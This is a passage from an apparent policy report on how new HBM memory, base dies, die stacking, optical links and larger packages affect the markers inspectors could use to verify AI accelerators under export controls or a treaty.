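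The large number of items and locations partly offsets the saving per item. A foundry inspector who recognises a design has identified every wafer printed with those masks, while modules have to be counted one by one. Baker found that leading chip makers each reported fewer than 20 modern plants, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000 in 2023.

Random sampling would reduce the work. Inspectors could choose serial numbers from a register and ask the owners to produce those modules. Baker gives a formula for the number they would have to check, which for a single round of inspections is:

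n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M / N)

If 10,000 of 10 million registered modules were missing, inspectors would need to check only about 2,300 for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If each check put 100 accelerators out of use for a day, as Baker assumes, a yearly round of checks would reduce total operating time by about 0.006%.

Sampling is much worse at detecting small diversions. To have the same chance of noticing that 16 modules were missing, inspectors would have to check about 1.4 million. Sealing crates and reconciling counts each time modules change hands would be a cheaper way to stop such losses during production and transport.

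## How new memory, stacking and optics move the markers

In an H100, one large processor die contains the memory controllers and the circuits that drive the memory connections. Stacks of HBM sit beside it on an interposer, and copper links connect it to other accelerators. Designers are changing every part of this layout. Some changes hide features that an inspector could have used to identify the chip, while others make those features visible to a different company.

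### Faster stacks

Nvidia's Rubin uses the HBM4 generation of memory. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 specification in April 2025. At the standard rate of 8 gigabits per second per connection, each stack carries about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). Memory makers already exceed that rate. Micron's stacks run at more than 11 gigabits per second per connection and deliver over 2.8 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026).

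A rule that flagged packages with five or more stacks would have caught nearly all recent accelerators, but it would now miss a chip with two of Micron's stacks, which together supply more bandwidth than the six in an H200. Lowering the threshold to two would also flag programmable chips with old, slow HBM. An inspector therefore needs to know the generation of the memory as well as the number of stacks.

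With HBM4, an inspector can also clear fewer packages by counting stacks. Five HBM3E stacks can't exceed 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the January 2026 limit for case-by-case review of exports to China. But at 13 gigabits per second, the fastest HBM4 rate that Yogananda and Li cite, two stacks could reach 6,656 GB/s, so the inspector could clear only packages with one stack.

Standard HBM4 strengthens one marker, the area that each memory stack's PHY takes up on the processor. This area grows from 11 to 15 square mm, according to figures from the chip design company GUC in Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*. Eight PHYs take up 120 square mm, which a specialist with the layout file could hardly miss.

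### Base dies from logic foundries

The base die at the bottom of an HBM stack passes data between the memory dies and the processor. Up to HBM3E, memory makers produced it on the same kind of process as the memory dies. Tom's Hardware explains that such a process could hardly fit the wiring for 2,048 connections, so memory makers turned to logic processes. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC's 12 nm logic process also lowers the base die's voltage from 1.1 to 0.8 volts and makes it about 1.5 times as efficient.

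SK Hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes them in its own foundry on a 4 nm process, according to 권 (2026, *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*). Chen and Wang report that Micron will use TSMC for the next version, HBM4E (*TSMC reportedly set to take over base-die production in HBM4E generation*). The suppliers are still changing, and Hsiao (2026) mentions reports that SK Hynix is considering Intel as well as TSMC (*Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*).

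Every stack needs one base die, so a foundry that makes base dies can see the demand for HBM directly. If a base die measures 11 by 11 mm, a wafer holds about 500. An order for 1,000 wafers would supply 500,000 stacks, enough for 62,500 accelerators with eight stacks each, before losses. TSMC also makes and packages most of the processors, so it could compare the numbers of base dies, processors and packages. A large surplus of base dies would suggest that someone was packaging accelerators elsewhere. The comparison would not include Samsung's own production.

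### Base dies and the 16/14 nm presumption

On a plain reading, the presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips covers the new HBM4 base dies. TSMC derived its 12 nm process from its 16 nm process, which uses non-planar transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory*. The Bureau of Industry and Security also uses "logic integrated circuit" in its HBM entry for a die that controls the memory and contains a PHY, a description that fits a base die well.

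The presumption is plainly wrong for a standard base die, which moves data and does no matrix arithmetic, but the memory makers can overcome it fairly easily. Micron is an approved designer, so its statement about performance is enough. SK Hynix and Samsung are not approved designers, but as South Korean companies they can use authorised status. Until the transition period ends, they can have this status without applying for approval. After that they must have applied, and the status lapses 180 days after the application. The rule may not apply to Samsung's own base dies, because the Bureau describes front-end fabricators as companies that make chips designed by someone else.

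A packager can also vouch for a chip by confirming that its estimated transistor count is below 30 billion. The table gives this estimate for one base die of 121 square mm, based on the same transistor densities used for processors. The Samsung figure assumes that Samsung's 4 nm process is as dense as TSMC's 5 nm family.

| Base die | Process | Presumption applies | Estimated transistors (billions) |
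|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | DRAM process | No | — |
| SK Hynix HBM4 | TSMC 12 nm | Yes | At least 3 |
| Samsung HBM4 | Samsung 4 nm | Probably not for its own designs | About 15 |
| Custom HBM4E | TSMC 3 nm | Yes | About 26 |

A single stack would stay below the threshold in every case. But the rule refers to the "final packaged" chip, and it is unclear whether that means the memory stack or the accelerator that will contain it. Almost any accelerator would exceed the threshold.

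The base dies may also affect how the law classifies a chip. Eight 3 nm base dies would add about 209 billion transistors to the estimate, as many as Nvidia's B300 has. This wouldn't change the classification of a large accelerator, which is already far above the threshold. But a single custom stack could change the classification of a small network chip by raising its count from 5 billion transistors to 31 billion.

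Base dies could also lower a chip's performance density by adding to its applicable die area. Nvidia had to keep the H20, whose die measures 814 square mm, below a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 to avoid the lower tier of controls. If base dies counted, the same die with eight HBM4 stacks would have an applicable area of 1,782 square mm. The chip could then have a TPP of up to about 2,850 and stay outside both tiers, because its density would still be below 1.6. A chip with two such dies and twelve stacks could have a TPP of up to 4,800. The Bureau could close this gap by stating that the base dies of memory stacks don't count towards the area.

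### Custom base dies

A base die made on a 3 nm process can hold logic as well as wiring. In August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, a custom version of HBM4E that moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die and connects the two with a narrower, faster link. Nvidia says this reduces the PHY and supporting circuits on the processor by up to 67%.

If the reduction applied equally to the PHY, each PHY would shrink from 15 to about 5 square mm. A specialist could still find eight of these blocks in a layout file, but they would look more like ordinary links between dies. A search for the standard HBM interface would find nothing, because Nvidia designed the link itself.

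Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) points out that outsiders can check the basis for only the 67% figure, which follows from the number of connections. Nvidia also advertises up to 25% more area for computing. Eight standard PHYs occupy 7.5% of a processor with 1,600 square mm of silicon, so shrinking them by two thirds would free 5% of the processor's area. The rest of the advertised gain would have to come from controllers, other supporting circuits and changes to the layout.

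NVHBM is not yet in any accelerator on sale. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* reports that HBM4E is still at the sampling stage and should launch in 2027. Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna Labs, is the first partner. Counterpoint expects Amazon to use NVHBM first in its Trainium4 accelerator, but TechRadar writes that Amazon has not said which chip will use the memory. Nvidia has announced that it will use the same technology in its future GPUs, so the processor-side marker could weaken across a large share of the market within a few years.

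The foundry that makes the base die would gain information in exchange. A custom base die works only with processors built for its link, whereas a standard one can be used with any company's processor. From an order for NVHBM base dies, the foundry could therefore tell the family of accelerators as well as the amount of memory. TSMC may see most of these orders. In September, 권 reported that Samsung had no firm contract to use TSMC's processes. A month later, Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* that Samsung had agreed to have TSMC make NVHBM base dies at 3 nm.

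A more radical step would put GPU cores in the base die of an HBM stack, making the stack both memory and accelerator. TweakTown's *The next-gen HBM chips will combine both GPU and HBM* describes a Korean newspaper report that Meta and Nvidia are working on this with SK Hynix and Samsung. US law excludes a package from the HBM paragraph if its "dominant function" is processing, but does not define how to measure dominance. Inspectors would have to check base die layouts for matrix engines, which no one has a reason to do today.

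### HBM without an interposer

JEDEC has also published a standard, SPHBM4 (Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory), that removes the main reason for putting HBM on an interposer. SPHBM4 uses the same memory dies as HBM4 but a different base die, and has 512 data connections instead of 2,048. Each connection runs four times as fast, so the total bandwidth is the same.

With a quarter as many connections as standard HBM4, the contacts can be much further apart. At a spacing of 150 micrometres, which ordinary package substrates can handle, 512 contacts fit in about 12 square mm, while the 2,048 contacts of standard HBM4 would need 46 square mm. The wiring also becomes manageable, because the data wires for one stack fill two layers of an ordinary substrate instead of seven.

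A designer with one processor die could therefore build an accelerator without CoWoS or any silicon bridge, and the wafer would no longer have dense fields of contacts. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* notes that a product with several processor dies might still use a bridge to join them, so the largest accelerators would probably keep some advanced packaging.

This change could weaken monitoring more than custom base dies could. Few companies can make interposers for large accelerators, while many can mount dies on an ordinary substrate, so inspectors would have many more packaging lines to watch. The stacks would remain visible, and JEDEC expects that packages could hold more of them because the wires to the processor can be longer. To calculate bandwidth, inspectors would need to use the new memory's higher rate per connection, because multiplying its 512 connections by the standard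 HBM4 rate gives only a quarter of the true figure.

SPHBM4 is a standard, but so far no accelerator has been named as using it. Its faster connections may use somewhat more power and add some delay, which would make it less appealing to designers who can get CoWoS capacity. Designers who can't, or who want to avoid attention, would have more reason to choose it.

### Stacked processor dies

Stacking dies shortens the wires between them and saves space in the package. The older method joins the dies with small solder bumps. Direct copper bonding, also called hybrid bonding, uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together so that the insulating material sticks. Heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse.

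The pads can be 9 micrometres apart, compared with about 45 for solder bumps, so 25 times as many fit in the same area. Data can move between two bonded dies almost as if they were a single die.

AMD stacks the compute dies of its MI355X on input/output dies and those of its MI455X on cache dies. Other designers can now buy parts for similar layouts. GUC (2026) offers an HBM4 PHY for a lower die, with vertical connections that carry signals and power to the logic die above. The compute die in such a design has no memory interface of its own, so a foundry worker who saw only the compute wafer would find small dies with matrix engines and no sign of HBM.

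Suppose a designer has an 800 square mm accelerator die on a 3 nm process with a TPP of 4,750. Half of the die does arithmetic, and the other half holds cache and connections. The designer moves the arithmetic to eight 3 nm dies of 50 square mm each, and the cache and connections to two 7 nm dies underneath. The cache and connections need somewhat more space at 7 nm, so each of those two dies is 250 square mm.

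| | One die | Stacked dies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest die (square mm) | 800 | 250 |
| Area seen from above (square mm) | 800 | 500 |
| Applicable die area (square mm) | 800 | 900 |
| TPP | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Performance density | 5.94 | 5.28 |
| US tier | Stricter | Lower |
| Estimated transistors (billions) | 173 | At least 119 |

The product can do exactly the same work, but its largest die is now too small to meet any sensible area threshold, and its performance density has fallen below the 5.92 limit for the stricter tier. The transistor estimate falls by almost a third because the older process fits fewer transistors per unit area. If the lower dies were also made on a 3 nm process and stayed the same size, the estimate would rise to 194 billion.

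If the older process used for the lower dies made planar transistors, those dies wouldn't count towards the applicable area. The density would then be 4,750 / 400, or 11.9, and the product would return to the stricter tier.

These legal effects make no difference for a powerful accelerator, because a TPP above 4,800 puts it in the stricter tier at any density. Even the stacked example has nearly four times the threshold of 30 billion transistors. US law therefore covers stacked chips fairly well as long as the manufacturer counts every layer, but a foundry that looks for large dies would miss the product.

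In other respects, stacking gives the foundry a better view of the finished product, because it learns earlier which dies belong together and in what ratio. TSMC classes its bonding process, SoIC, as front-end work, unlike CoWoS, and bonds the dies before they reach a packager. A separate packager would receive what looks like a single thick die and would need the foundry's records to know what was inside.

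Direct bonding is a poor marker on its own because ordinary CPUs use it. AMD's Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a 2022 gaming processor, has a 64-megabyte cache die bonded to its CPU die. AMD places blank silicon beside the cache to support the thinned die and carry away heat, so the outline of the upper layer doesn't show what it contains. AMD also sells server CPUs with the same kind of cache, and camera sensor makers have used direct bonding for years. Tracking purchases of bonding machines would therefore flag many factories that make no accelerators.

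### Memory on top of logic

Designers could also bond memory directly to the processor. The package would then need no interposer to connect them, and an inspector looking down on it would see one block of silicon with no memory stacks beside it.

Heat is the main obstacle to stacking memory on top of a high-performance processor. Tom's Hardware suggests that the memory would be hard to cool and that the memory and processor could damage each other. TSMC once planned 5 nm base dies for this kind of stacking, with connections 6–9 micrometres apart, but neither TSMC nor its partners mentioned them at a forum in November 2025.

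권 reports that SK Hynix's American subsidiary is hiring engineers to design logic dies for 3D-stacked DRAM with a US customer. SK Hynix has not named the foundry or said when a product might appear. The company is also considering making the memory cells and their control circuits separately, each on a suitable process, and then joining them. In that case, a logic foundry would make part of the memory, much as TSMC now makes base dies.

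Chinese companies have a strong reason to pursue alternatives to imported HBM. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would develop its own HBM, which ChangXin Memory Technologies or Huawei itself might make, according to AI Frontiers. The US definition of HBM would still cover this memory, but a treaty inspector who relied on the records of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would miss it.

AI Frontiers also notes that the US controls of December 2024 did not cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which will probably be essential for later generations of HBM. The same equipment could join domestic DRAM to a domestic processor. The combination would be especially hard to recognise if the processor used an older process, because it would lack both a leading process node and visible HBM. Inspectors at the bonding line could still identify it, because they would see memory wafers being bonded to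 logic wafers.

### Optical links in the package

An electrical signal at 200 gigabits per second fades within a short distance on a circuit board. Data centres therefore convert signals to light for longer connections, usually in pluggable modules at the edge of a machine. The electrical signal still has to cross the board to reach the module, and keeping it readable takes extra circuits and power.

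Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals next to the chip. A small optical engine on the package substrate contains modulators, which write the data onto a beam of light, and detectors, which read incoming light. The laser often sits elsewhere because heat shortens its life. Optical fibres leave the package where copper wires used to.

Network switches adopted co-packaged optics first. Broadcom built them into a version of its Tomahawk 5 switch chip, and Nvidia announced switches with them in March 2025. Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X still send electrical signals out of the package. An inspector who finds optical engines today is therefore more likely to be looking at a switch than an accelerator.

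If accelerators also adopt optical links, the number of fibres could help to distinguish them from switches. An accelerator with 3.6 TB/s of link bandwidth, about as much as the MI455X has, sends 14,400 gigabits per second in each direction. At 200 gigabits per second per fibre, it would need 72 fibres each way, while a switch with 512 lanes at that speed would need 512. But one fibre can carry several colours of light, so an inspector would also need to know how many colours each fibre carries.

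Optics would weaken other markers. The rows of electrical transceivers at the edge of a die could shrink, because a signal that travels only a few millimetres needs simpler circuits. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* proposes replacing the HBM stacks beside the processor with optical chiplets that connect to shared memory elsewhere. Such an accelerator could leave the packaging line without any HBM, and its memory would be in a separate box.

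### Larger packages

Interposers have grown so large that they fit badly on a round wafer. A 300 mm wafer holds only nine square interposers of 4,700 square mm, while a square panel 300 mm on each side would hold 16, so packagers are developing panel processes. A rule that limited or recorded the number of CoWoS wafers would need a new unit if production moved to panels. The simplest would be total interposer area.

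A package can be as large as a whole wafer, such as the one in which Tesla joined 25 of its D1 processors. Like Cerebras's wafer-scale processors, this package would be easy to recognise but would count as only one item in a register.

### How often a technical annex would need revision

The markers most likely to last are the total area of advanced silicon in a product and the total bandwidth of its memory, because a powerful accelerator needs a lot of both even if designers divide the silicon or move the memory. The size of the largest die and the memory interface on the processor are the least durable markers, because stacking and custom base dies remove them without reducing performance. The interposer is moderately durable, since it will probably remain common in the largest accelerators, but smaller ones may soon not need one.

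Even the durable markers need updated thresholds. TPP per transistor rose by about 29% a year between Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, and the bandwidth of one HBM stack rose by about 36% a year between the H100's generation and Micron's HBM4. At those rates, after three years without revision, a transistor threshold would allow about 2.1 times as much performance as intended, and a limit on stacks would allow about 2.5 times as much bandwidth. Yearly revisions would keep both to about a third more than intended. The Bureau has changed its chip rules about once a year since 2022.

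New formats such as SPHBM4 require changes to the definitions as well as the numbers. Inspectors would usually have only a little warning. Micron announced volume production of HBM4 about eleven months after JEDEC published the standard, which is less time than governments often need to amend a treaty. An annex that a technical committee could update without new ratification would be much easier to keep current. Private designs such as NVHBM have no public specification, so the committee would also need designers to disclose new memory interfaces before production starts.
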